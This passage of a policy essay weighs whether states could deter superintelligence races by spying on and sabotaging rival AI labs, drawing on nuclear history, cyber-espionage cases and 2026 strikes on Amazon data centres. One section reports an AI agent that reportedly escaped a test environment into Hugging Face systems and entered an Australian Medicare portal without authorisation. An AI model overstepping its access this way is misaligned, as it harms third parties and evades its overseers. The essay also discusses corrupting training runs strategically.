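| 5% | 100% | 10% | 34% |
| 5% | 80% | 1% | 81% |
| 1% | 80% | 10% | 7% |
| 20% | 80% | 10% | 67% |

Perfect detection barely helps, because most of the errors are false alarms about harmless projects. Cutting the false alarm rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent helps far more. The last two rows show why governments can keep arguing over the same report. An official who thinks a rival is probably restrained and one who thinks it is probably racing will draw different conclusions from the same alarm, and neither can prove that their initial estimate is right.

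Spreading development across more laboratories produces more false alarms. If the service reviews ten harmless laboratories every quarter, it should expect about four false alarms a year at the 10 per cent rate. Watching a rival more closely also produces more of them, unless better evidence lowers the rate.

The American network that detected the Soviet nuclear test of 1949 had already raised 111 false alarms, which Burr attributes to natural events such as earthquakes. These did little harm because analysts could check them. After the 112th alarm, aircraft collected more air samples, two laboratories analysed the debris separately, and British flights also found traces. President Truman announced the test only after the scientists agreed.

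With AI too, if a second alarm came from a separate source with the same error rates, the chance of a real bid would rise from 30 to 77 per cent. But the sources have to be independent. Curveball was behind nearly a hundred intelligence reports, which made one man's fabrications look like a large body of evidence. If several agencies inferred a secret training run from the same electricity reading, their reports would likewise rest on a single piece of evidence. Inspectors could provide a separate check, since they could examine what the chips were doing.

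### When the other side is lying

These error rates hold only if the rival is not trying to change them. A state can lower the chance of detection by hiding a real project, or cause more false alarms by making harmless activity look threatening. If deception halved the detection rate to 40 per cent and doubled the false-alarm rate to 20 per cent, fewer than one alarm in ten would be true.

Analysts have often been wrong without being deceived. Steury rejects the suggestion that a Soviet deception programme caused the mistake about uranium. But India planned its work around American satellites, and Saddam Hussein left it unclear whether he still had weapons, most likely to deter Iran. That ambiguity helped convince American analysts that he did.

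Arnold expects that states under a threat of sabotage would mostly understate their AI progress. A state that was ahead would want to appear behind, and advanced AI might help it write convincing false evidence. It could also hide much of its lead without forgery, by releasing a mediocre model and keeping the best one for its own researchers. AI companies have the opposite incentive when they are raising money, because claims of rapid progress attract investors. An analyst might therefore have to correct for both a company's exaggeration and its government's understatement about the same laboratory.

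A site visit does not necessarily reveal a hidden facility. A former Argentine official told researchers that an American embassy attaché, prompted by satellite images, asked to inspect a site that was secretly a uranium-enrichment plant. Bollfrass recounts that the Argentines camouflaged everything and gave him a tour, and he left without talking to anyone. The deception would have been much harder under an inspection agreement that allowed him to question the staff and take samples.

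## Why spying on a laboratory looks like preparing to attack it

To estimate a rival's AI progress more accurately, a government needs closer access, and much of what it wants to know is on the laboratory's computers. Sooner or later the laboratory will find an intruder there and have to work out whether the intruder came to read its files or to sabotage its next model.

The international relations scholars John Herz, in the 1950s, and Robert Jervis, in the 1970s, developed the idea of the security dilemma, in which a state arms to protect itself, its neighbours feel threatened and respond, and everyone ends up less safe. In *Roundtable 10-6* (Nye, Kollars and colleagues, 2018), the political scientist Jon Lindsay recalls that Jervis thought the dilemma "doubly dangerous" when attackers have the advantage and nobody can tell offensive from defensive preparations. Neighbours have little to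 fear from a wall because it can't move, but a tank can defend a border or cross it. Ben Buchanan, who draws a similar contrast in Defense One's *Writing the Rules of Cyberwar* (2017), thinks offensive and defensive preparations are even harder to tell apart in computer networks, and calls the result the cybersecurity dilemma.

### How reading turns into wrecking

A state that merely wants the option of sabotaging a rival's training run usually has to break in long before it has decided to do so. A country can build a missile at home and keep it there until a war. But as Buchanan explains in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, a cyberattack that does serious, targeted damage usually has to be designed for one particular network, and the designers need to study that network from inside. Spying software prepared the way for Stuxnet, for example.

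States also break into computers to defend themselves. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), describe the agency's response to a group of Chinese hackers it called BYZANTINE CANDOR. According to an extract from Buchanan's book, the NSA got into five computers the group used for its operations and learned its future targets and new tools. American defenders could use this information to block attacks. A Chinese official who found the NSA on those machines would have had little reason to believe its purpose was defensive.

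The same access can be used to spy or to sabotage. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020) cites a 2013 textbook from China's Academy of Military Science, which says that an operator can turn surveillance into attack by pressing a key. The paper also gives some evidence that the hackers who blacked out part of Ukraine in 2015 had begun by spying. A spy who intends no sabotage can still do damage by accident. Snowden claimed that a bungled American espionage attempt cut off Syria's internet connection in 2012, though Buchanan could not confirm it.

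The victim has a few clues to the intruder's purpose, though Buchanan and Cunningham consider none of them reliable. Someone inside the controls of a cooling plant is probably planning sabotage rather than gathering information, and a sudden increase in communication with hidden software may mean that an attack is near. The intruder can't offer much reassurance, because admitting to the break-in would help the victim end it, and a spy who means no harm now may later be ordered to attack.

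### Two alarms and a long calm

In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq, somebody broke into American military networks. Officials feared that Saddam Hussein's hackers were about to disrupt the deployment. Investigators traced the intrusion, which they named Solar Sunrise, to three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor. In another case, Moonlight Maze, Russian hackers collected information from unclassified American systems in 1998 and 1999. The deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, told Congress that the country was "in the middle of a cyber war", although the hackers had only been spying.

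Neither alarm led to an attack, and states have mostly shown restraint since. A Cato Institute analysis of state cyber operations between 2000 and 2016 found that attacks rarely provoked further attacks. In *China's Cyber Crisis Management*, Segal expects Washington and Beijing to accept cyber-espionage as a constant and react to it less.

This is strong evidence about peacetime. Buchanan accepts it but worries about an intrusion discovered during a crisis, when leaders are frightened and have little time. Buchanan and Cunningham could not test that case in 2020 because the most recent serious military crisis between the United States and China was an aircraft collision in 2001, before either country had developed offensive cyber forces. They conclude that the danger is real but unproven. A government that thought a rival was months from superintelligence would be in something like a permanent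 crisis, so the peacetime record may be a poor guide to how it would behave.

### An intruder in the training run

Suppose engineers at an American laboratory discover, two days into a month-long training run, that somebody has gained control of the machines that store the model's weights. Investigators are fairly confident that it is Chinese intelligence. Before the discovery, officials would have put the chance that such an intruder was preparing sabotage at 20 per cent. Control of those machines is useful to spies as well as saboteurs, so suppose investigators would find it in 90 per cent of sabotage operations and 80 per cent of spying operations. The chance of sabotage is then

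0.20 × 0.90 / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.80) ≈ 0.22

The finding has barely changed the officials' view of the intruder's purpose. Code designed to corrupt the weights would show that the intruder intended sabotage, but suppose only half of saboteurs install it this early. If the engineers search for such code and find none, the chance of sabotage falls to about 12 per cent.

If searching means stopping the run for five days, and continuing a corrupted run would waste the whole 30-day month, the company should stop whenever the chance of sabotage exceeds 5/30, or about 17 per cent. At 22 per cent, it stops. A spy who only wanted to read has then delayed the project by five days, and the company could reasonably suspect that the delay was the aim.

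Stopping is only one of the choices, and the other side may misread any of them.

| Response | What it could achieve | What the other side might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Company watches the intruder quietly | Shows what the intruder wants | If it finds out later, that the files were bait |
| Company removes the intruder and tightens security | Protects the run, if nothing was missed | The laboratory has something new to hide |
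| Company pauses the run | Gives time to check weights and data | A break-in is enough to slow the project |
| Government protests in private | Lets the other side explain or withdraw | Spying is tolerable if it stays quiet |
| Government makes a public accusation | Warns allies and other laboratories | The government now has to respond |
| Government breaks into the intruder's systems | May reveal the intruder's orders | A counterattack is coming |
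| Government disables the intruder's systems | Ends this operation | Spying has given way to attack |

*The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) explains that in the Cold War, a crisis was stable if one side's moves reduced the other's incentive to do something dangerous. By that standard, a private protest is the best response to an intrusion, although it does little to protect the training run. The victim could also break into the intruder's systems, as the United States did to Russian computers during Moonlight Maze. This might reveal whether the intruder is spying or preparing to attack, but it would leave the intruder with the same uncertainty about the victim.

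Buchanan and Cunningham describe four ways a government might react to such a discovery during a crisis. It might fear an attack and strike first, or use the intrusion as an excuse for a fight it already wanted. It might also decide that the threat is mostly bluster, or take the threat seriously but hold back because a war would be worse. They give several reasons leaders might assume the worst, including anger and the fear of losing a military advantage. Senior officials may also not know how routine intrusions are, and the specialists who do may not be part of the discussion. This could be a particular problem with AI because the people who understand the training run work for a company.

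Mutual assured AI malfunction makes it harder to guess whether a break-in is meant for spying or sabotage. Announcing a readiness to sabotage, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, may help to contain a crisis after an attack, but it makes every earlier break-in look more suspicious. If officials start from a 50 per cent chance of sabotage instead of 20 per cent, the same discovery raises their estimate to 53 per cent.

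A laboratory that knows it is below the red line has nothing to fear from an intruder that will only read until the line is crossed, provided both governments put the line in the same place and the intruder understands what it reads. Neither condition is assured, so a defender of the regime could not dismiss the laboratory's fear by replying that the threat is conditional.

### Locks that blind the watcher

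Barnett and Scher describe a balance in which a laboratory keeps thieves out while letting rival states see in. Even a laboratory that had struck this balance would probably lose it after discovering its first break-in. Engineers who find a foreign intelligence service in their messaging system will close the flaw it used and move sensitive work elsewhere. They can't sensibly leave the flaw open for Beijing, because criminals may find it too, and the company will now aim for tighter security than it did before.

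The repair also cuts off the watcher's access. With a breakout time of 90 days, as in the earlier example, the first report has to arrive within 46 days. A service that has just lost its access may need longer than that to regain it, since Buchanan and Cunningham describe getting into a network and staying there as difficult, expensive and specific to each target. Meanwhile, the watcher stops receiving information from the laboratory, which would also happen before a secret dash for superintelligence. The watcher now faces the same kind of uncertainty as the victim did when it found the intruder, and is just as tempted to assume the worst.

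Arnold's fourth objection to mutual assured AI malfunction, in AI Frontiers, is that espionage is itself destabilising. Rivals will respond with extreme secrecy and counter-espionage, and monitoring a rival's progress differs little from stealing its secrets to get there first. The difference is smallest for algorithms, because an agency has to understand a new training method to judge whether it brings a rival close to an intelligence recursion, and its own country's laboratories could then use the method. Even if the agency promised not to share it, the rival could not check.

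The leader in AI has more to lose from espionage than a trailing state does. A trailing state has two reasons to break in, to monitor the leader's work and to steal it, and the leader, knowing this, will treat even genuine monitoring as theft. Theft might make the contest more stable by preventing the long lead that rivals fear. But it does this by speeding up the slower project, which works against a regime meant to postpone superintelligence. An inspector admitted by agreement could answer a narrow question about compliance without taking the laboratory's methods, at least if the privacy-preserving tools work, whereas a spy has to take the evidence before deciding how to use it.

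### Satellites and intruders

The best-known reply is that the Cold War powers came to tolerate being watched. Arnold accepts that the United States and the Soviet Union allowed each other some leeway, but adds that botched spy missions almost led to dangerous escalation. At the height of the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace. Lindsay observes that the incident might have started a world war but did not. By 1972 the two governments had agreed in treaties not to interfere with the satellites each used to check the other's compliance.

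Satellite reconnaissance is a poor analogy for network intrusion. A reconnaissance satellite stays outside the other country's territory and can photograph a data centre, but it can't corrupt a training run or copy model weights. The watched state can usually track the satellite's orbit, and nobody expects its camera to be used as a weapon. The two governments could therefore tolerate satellites without exposing themselves to sabotage.

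Buchanan himself compares hacking to what he calls "close access" collection, which includes human agents and aircraft or submarines that enter another state's territory. This is a much closer comparison, since a human agent can also spy one day and sabotage the next. The superpowers never permitted this kind of spying by treaty. They shot down planes and imprisoned agents, but did not go to war over such missions.

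Lindsay uses this part of the record to make a better case for calm. He argues that through the contest between spies and spy-catchers, each side learned what the other cared about and where it would resist. He also thinks that an intruder with good access usually prefers to keep spying than to attack, since a failed attack would expose its methods and end its collection of intelligence. Both arguments help explain why cyber-espionage has caused so little fighting. But the second is much weaker if the intruder's government has announced that it will sabotage any project that crosses a red line, because the victim then knows that the intruder is prepared to sacrifice its access.

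### When nobody sent the intruder

In 2026 governments began to encounter intrusions that no person had ordered. On 18 June an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with little supervision, entered a statistics portal run by Australia's Medicare system without authorisation. OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records, and that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*, OpenAI had already admitted that its agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

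The Australian case was harmless enough, but the response was slow. According to the dates in TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, OpenAI took 54 days to discover the intrusion and another 30 to notify the agency that runs the portal, by emailing a public mailbox. The agency took five more days to tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence service. The total delay was 89 days, nearly as long as a 90-day breakout.

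Even then, people disagreed about what had happened. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had found a way around repeated refusals. Alexander Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reports that archived copies of the site suggest it may have left the files open to any visitor. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Alexander Martin it was unclear whether this was a hack "in the normal sense of the term". As of late September, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs.

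Now suppose that the agent belongs to a Chinese company and the network to an American laboratory in the middle of a training run. The laboratory can see where the connection came from and what the agent touched. An agent that made no effort to hide, or looked only for things that fit some harmless task, might be a stray, but a competent spy could imitate both, and Chinese military texts recommend making an intrusion look like somebody else's work. The best evidence would be the company's records of what its staff had asked for and what the agent then did. Those would be in China, and Washington would have to decide whether to believe them. Australia had to wait months for an incomplete account, even though the company it was dealing with came from an allied country and the chief executive took the prime minister's call.

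Nina Kollars, another contributor to the roundtable, suggests that governments may be slower to retaliate when they are unsure whether an intruder works for a state. Stray AI agents could have this effect if they become common enough for officials to expect an innocent explanation, but they would also give real saboteurs a ready excuse. In a crisis, doubt may not restrain anyone. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that states that are unsure who is responsible can blame the wrong party and retaliate without cause.

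### Hotlines, tacit rules and forbidden targets

A hotline would help most with accidents. A government that learned of a stray AI agent could warn the other side before it found the agent, and send the company's records. Buchanan and Cunningham noted in 2020 that the United States had a direct line to Russia for cyber incidents, but only a general defence line and a cybercrime line to China. The AI-incident channel that the United States and China promised in September 2026 would fill part of this gap once it works. A hotline would be much less useful for actual espionage, because a government would deny spying whether or not it was guilty.

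Tacit rules need no negotiation, and the United States and China may already have one that tolerates ordinary spying. A stricter rule, that intruders may read but not alter anything, would suit a regime built on espionage, but the victim could not tell whether an intruder was obeying it until something broke. Such a rule also depends on both sides seeing that a discovered spy might start a conflict. Buchanan and Cunningham found that Chinese military writers knew spying and attack used the same methods but did not discuss how this might happen, while American officials knew of the risk and were confident they could manage it. The Chinese sources are now about a decade old, so Chinese thinking may have changed.

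Limits on targets look more promising. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, warns that a nuclear power might mistake espionage for an attack on its deterrent, and Chinese scholars have endorsed proposals for both countries to stay out of nuclear command networks. A similar rule for AI might tolerate spying on a laboratory's messages but put the machines that train models and store weights off limits. An intruder in the email system would then be fairly easy to recognise as a spy. But saboteurs need access to those machines well in advance, and some of the best evidence about a model is stored there too. A government that kept the rule would give up much of its ability to sabotage a training run from within.

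Buchanan's remedies include better basic defences for everyone, more trust between the strongest states, and goodwill gestures that require sacrifices, such as disclosing software flaws instead of saving them for later attacks. The Belfer Center adds that hoarding such flaws leaves a country's own infrastructure exposed. Buchanan wants fewer successful intrusions because each one can cause a scare. This conflicts with Hendrycks and colleagues' advice against hardening AI projects.

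Hendrycks and colleagues also mention joint off-switches, which would let rival governments halt a project together. If such a switch worked, saboteurs would have less reason to hide in a laboratory's network in advance, and officials who found an intruder there could more plausibly assume the intruder was only spying. But the governments would have to agree to install the switch, and each would want to inspect it.

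## What sabotage and strikes have achieved

A government thinking of sabotaging a rival's AI project needs to know how long the damage would last. No state is publicly known to have stopped another's frontier training run, so the best evidence comes from attacks on weapons programmes and, since March 2026, on commercial data centres.

### Heavy water, a reactor and centrifuges

During the Second World War the Allies tried to stop German physicists from getting heavy water for a nuclear reactor from a plant at Vemork in Norway. A British glider raid failed in November 1942, and about 40 men died. Norwegian commandos wrecked the production equipment in February 1943 without losing anyone, but the Germans had the plant running again within months. American bombers attacked it that November, killing some 20 civilians, and the Germans decided to move the remaining heavy water to Germany. In February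 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it. Eighteen people died, most of them Norwegian civilians.

The Allied campaign against Germany's heavy water supply succeeded in that Germany never had enough to start a chain reaction. But it may not have delayed a German bomb at all, because the German authorities had decided in 1942 not to attempt one on an industrial scale. The campaign also took several attacks, which the Allies could keep making because they were already at war.

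On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was building near Baghdad, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician. The UN Security Council condemned the raid. Iraq lost its most obvious route to plutonium, but the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that it then tried much harder to get a bomb. Before the raid, Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build one without firmly committing to it. Afterwards, Saddam Hussein began a secret weapons programme and freed a leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention to run it. The programme was inefficient and had to rely on uranium enrichment, which was slower, but ten years later Iraq was close to being able to make a weapon.

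Iraq might have made the same decision anyway, and it still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. But inspectors, who could visit the French reactor, missed the enrichment programme. An attack on a visible AI project could likewise leave the attacker facing a hidden one.

Iran removed about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz in late 2009 and early 2010, probably because of the Stuxnet worm, which killed nobody. According to the journalist David Sanger, the Obama administration internally estimated that the worm had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by 18 months to two years, though some officials and outside experts were sceptical. Ivanka Barzashka, in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), pointed out that Iran kept increasing its enrichment capacity, and argued that the attack may even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses it could fix. Iran replaced the centrifuges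 and built up its own hacking forces, which American officials later blamed for attacks on American banks.

Claims about North Korea are harder to assess. In 2017 the New York Times reported that President Obama had ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on its missile programme in 2014. Seven of the eight Musudan missiles that North Korea tested in 2016 failed, but sceptics replied that new missiles often fail without sabotage. North Korea changed to a different engine and tested its first intercontinental missile in July 2017, so any sabotage did not delay the programme for long. A secretly corrupted AI training run would be just as hard to assess, since even the saboteur might not know whether the sabotage or an ordinary bug had spoiled the model.

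### Iran since June 2025

Iran has also responded to sabotage by moving closer to a bomb. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz, and Iran blamed Israel. Within a week Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, for the first time.

In June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites and killed several leading nuclear scientists. The United States joined the attack and bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Iran reported more than 1,000 deaths over the twelve days of fighting. A leaked preliminary assessment from the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months. The Pentagon later estimated one to two years, while Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could resume some enrichment within months.

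These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Rebuilding a ruined enrichment plant takes much longer than setting up a small one elsewhere with surviving centrifuges. The agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of 60 per cent uranium when the attacks began, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in early July. By November 2025 inspectors still could not verify where the uranium was, so the strikes had damaged inspection, the best means of finding out what remained, as well as the buildings.

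The delay did not settle the dispute. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The two sides signed a memorandum in June to end the war, but *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Altawell, 2026) describes American and Iranian strikes resuming in July.

### Drones against Amazon

Iran retaliated in March 2026 against countries that hosted American forces, and its targets included data centres. On 1 March, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, objects hit an Amazon facility in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. Firefighters cut off the power, including the backup generators. Amazon later said that drones had directly struck two of its Emirati facilities and that another drone had landed near a facility in Bahrain. WTOP News' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data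 centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reports structural damage, loss of power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting.

Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into at least three "availability zones", separate groups of data centres that can take over from one another. The zones in a region are within 100 kilometres of each other so that data can travel between them quickly. Having separate zones protects customers against an ordinary fire, but much less against an air campaign. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the strikes disabled two of the three Emirati zones and one in Bahrain.

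About 60 Amazon services failed at first. Customers had trouble renting virtual computers, opening stored files, using databases and running software. The failures also affected three large Emirati banks, the payment firms Hubpay and Alaan, and Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery app. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked the Bahrain site because it supported the American military. Amazon declined to comment on the claim.

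Amazon's forecasts got steadily worse.

| Date in 2026 | What Amazon told customers |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Several hours to reconnect the first zone |
| 2 March, morning | At least a day |
| 2 March, evening | A "prolonged" recovery |
| 30 April | Several months |
| 15 September | Data held only in one Emirati zone cannot be restored |

Amazon made software repairs first. Its updates, reproduced in Securiti's *Major Service Disruption* (2026), show that by 3 March customers could save new files and read them back, but access to many older files depended on repairing the buildings. Two weeks later, Amazon was still limiting use of its storage service. At the end of April, Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reported 37 disrupted services in the Emirates, where Amazon had suspended billing.

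Bahrain's data centres were damaged less than those in the Emirates at first but ended up worse off. The database company MongoDB recorded in its incident log, *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), that its customers' systems in Bahrain had stopped working by 1 April and could not be moved. In July the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's infrastructure there with cruise missiles, but Altawell notes that nobody had independently verified this. The Bahrain region was effectively offline by September, according to Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026). Amazon said it was replacing the damaged infrastructure in the Emirates but gave no completion date. Its statement, copied on StatusGator's *Monitoring Dashboard*, also listed the third Emirati zone as affected, although in March Amazon had described that zone as working normally.

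Yet most of the customers' work survived. Amazon said in September that most customers had resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. Some recovered very quickly. Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026) shows that the software company had restored part of its service elsewhere by 2 March. Customers without copies elsewhere did much worse, and some could not legally make them. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that public agencies, banks and hospitals often have to keep their data inside the country.

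The Modern War Institute reports that another Iranian attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai a month later, and that Iran then declared eighteen technology companies legitimate targets. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, the first part of a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi.

The Emirates responded by reconsidering that campus. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites people familiar with the project who expect the government to spread most of it over several sites, put some facilities underground and add air defences. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned. OpenAI had still not signed a lease there by September, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Amazon is still expanding.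 It plans to spend $220 billion on infrastructure and other capital projects this year, and has announced another large campus in Louisiana.

A few drones put expensive buildings out of use for more than six months, but interrupted most of the work for much less time. The strikes came during a war already under way, so they are weak evidence of how Washington or Beijing would respond to a strike on a data centre in peacetime.

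### How an AI project differs from a centrifuge hall

An AI project is in some ways an easier target than an enrichment plant, because its chips are scarce and its buildings are hard to hide. A data centre in open country is far more exposed than Iran's Fordow plant, which was built inside a mountain. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that losing cooling or electrical equipment can take a large cluster offline even if the chips survive.

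Unlike a centrifuge, a model can be copied over a network. A connection carrying 100 gigabits a second could transfer a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, in 80 seconds. The full saved state of a training run, which also includes working numbers that the training program needs, might be ten times as large and take about 13 minutes. Laboratories save these states regularly because hardware often fails. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 and still spent more than 90 per cent of that time training.

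The delay from a strike therefore depends mostly on what other chips the laboratory can use. Suppose an attack closes a data centre when a training run there has 30 days left, a recent saved state exists elsewhere, and moving the run takes ten days.

| Capacity of the replacement site | Time to finish | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the original | 40 days | 10 days |
| Half | 70 days | 40 days |
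| One tenth | 310 days | 280 days |

A laboratory might find the capacity by taking chips away from its customers. If a government regarded the project as vital, it could order other companies to give up theirs. A strike would then do more harm to people using ordinary AI services than to the training run it was meant to stop.

Destroying more chips helps less than one might expect while factories keep delivering new ones. Take Gan's assumption that a country's computing capacity doubles every six months. Over those six months, deliveries add as much capacity as the country had at the start. If an attack destroys a fraction f of that capacity and deliveries continue on schedule, the country regains its earlier total after

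6 × log₂(1 + f) months.

Losing half its computing capacity would set the project back about three and a half months, and losing all of it would set it back six. The new chips would also need buildings and electricity, so recovery could take much longer if the attack also destroyed the sites meant to receive them. An attacker that wanted a longer delay would also have to interrupt the supply of chips, as Hendrycks and Khoja suggest, and that would hurt many companies and countries with no part in the project.

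Secret corruption could defeat the backups, because the laboratory would be saving the damaged model. If engineers discovered the problem 20 days after it began, they would have to work out which earlier saved state was clean, return to it, and repeat those 20 days. This is probably the closest AI equivalent to Stuxnet, whose victims spent months not knowing why their machines kept failing.

Sabotage and strikes work poorly against a finished model. If a laboratory has already trained a system that can do AI research, attackers would have to find every copy, and running one copy takes far fewer chips than training the system did. Iran's uranium stockpile poses a similar problem, since bombing the plant that produced it does not remove it. An attack is therefore much more useful before the dangerous capability exists, but that is also when the attacker is least certain that the project will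 ever produce it.

### Burying and dispersing

The Emirati plans have revived an argument about how to protect data centres. In the Semafor article *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, Jones (2026) quotes Larry Hall, who sells bunkers, as saying that a new hardened underground facility in the United States costs more than $2,000 a square foot, twice the price of building above ground. An underground shelter the size of a Manhattan block might cost $200 million before adding cooling, power or servers. Hall has an interest in making bunkers sound affordable, but the shelter does seem to be a small part of the total cost. Ten such shelters would cost $2 billion, while the first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi project costs $30 billion.

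Time is a bigger obstacle, as Hall estimates that an underground facility takes more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three above ground. That delay could put a laboratory well behind when the largest sites double in capacity every seven months. A buried data centre also still needs cooling and power, so some vulnerable equipment is likely to remain outside. Brookings doubts that hardening can reliably stop sustained attacks by cheap drones or protect the power supply.

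Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told Jones that the cheapest protection is to keep copies of the data in different regions. He is right about data, but a copied model still needs chips to run on. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) says full fault tolerance requires duplicating the whole system, including the AI hardware. To close the gaps it sees in American resilience, it calls for at least $500 billion of extra investment in computing by 2030, but only $2 billion for cyber and physical defences.

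A company could disperse its chips without leaving half of them idle, by using every site for ordinary work and reassigning sites in an emergency. It could also split one training run between sites, as Google said it did for Gemini Ultra in 2023. But the chips must exchange results constantly, so long distances and slow connections make training less efficient. Keeping the sites close together helps, though this may leave them within reach of the same attack, as Amazon's were.

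Hendrycks and colleagues advise states not to harden their AI projects, but the Emirates seem to be hardening theirs after a few weeks of attacks. The United States and China may feel less need to do so. The Modern War Institute expects that most of their data centres will be protected from all but the most aggressive strikes because they are on home territory. If either government started burying or scattering its sites, both spies and inspectors would have more places to find.

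### When a delay is worth having

Suppose the attacker is six months behind, like the trailing country in Gan's model. If it delays the leader by four months, it is still two months behind and has made an enemy. A nine-month delay puts it three months ahead if the leader does not sabotage its project in return. Such a delay is valuable to a state that wants to win the race, but much less valuable to one that wants nobody to build superintelligence, unless that state also stops its own work.

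To hold a project back indefinitely, the attacker has to strike again before the victim makes up the lost ground. If each attack stopped work for six months but the next took ten months to prepare, the laboratory would get four months of work done in every ten. Because it would keep its saved models and code, its progress would accumulate, and a project with a year of work left would finish after 30 months. The interval between attacks would grow if the attacker began to run out of workable methods, as Barnett and Scher fear.

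Those 30 months would be valuable if the two governments used them to negotiate. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is some evidence of how much an agreement can add. Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000, removing many times the number it had lost to Stuxnet, and shipped out nearly all its enriched uranium. American officials estimated that this lengthened its breakout time from two or three months to about a year, and inspectors could check that Iran was complying. Supporters of sabotage can argue that it gave diplomats time, though sanctions probably did more to persuade Iran to negotiate.

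The deal was also fragile. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. By then the limits had been in force for about three and a half years, longer than even the Pentagon's estimate of the delay caused by the 2025 bombing.

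## Whether threats of sabotage deter or escalate

Sabotage usually delays AI development by only months, so an attacker who wants a longer delay has to keep attacking. A successful threat would take far less effort, because the attacker would not have to carry it out. Whether a threat works depends on what the threatened government thinks it would lose by continuing development and what it expects to happen if it stops.

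### What a threat needs

MIRI lists seven conditions for deterrence. The rival must be unable to get what it wants without crossing the red line, the threatening state must be able to see a crossing, and both must know where the line is. The rival must also believe that the threatening state has the means to attack and the will to use them. The harm to the rival from crossing the line must outweigh the gain, and its leaders must actually weigh the two.

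MIRI's list leaves out assurance, the promise not to attack a party that complies. Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped found the theory of deterrence, observed that a gunman who warns someone not to take another step also implies that he won't shoot if the person stops. A person who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney check mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) for seven features that they think made nuclear deterrence work. They think MAIM clearly lacks four: an unmistakable red line, visibility, knowledge of who attacked, and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure about the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM works by prevention rather than retaliation. This addresses the problem of knowing who attacked, but prevention depends even more than retaliation on a clear red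 line and good visibility.

### A line that both sides can see

A government could approach superintelligence in steps that each look too small to fight over. If the share of a laboratory's research that AI systems do on their own rose by three percentage points a month, it would go from 10 per cent to 100 in two and a half years without a sudden change that a rival could point to. Critics call this salami slicing, after the way a state can take disputed territory a little at a time.

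Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can deter even when its threshold is vague. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival seems eager to test the threshold. Courts also apply vague standards such as "reasonable". Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds that Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but is probably more careful than it would be if NATO countries never responded.

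In all these examples, though, people can see the act, such as a blackout or a fighter jet in the wrong airspace, even when they are unsure of the threshold. With research automation, a government may not know what has happened inside a building. A court deciding what was reasonable also hears both sides, unlike a government working from intercepted messages. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that vagueness has limits and would not defend a line drawn at "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), because the term means too little to shape anyone's expectations.

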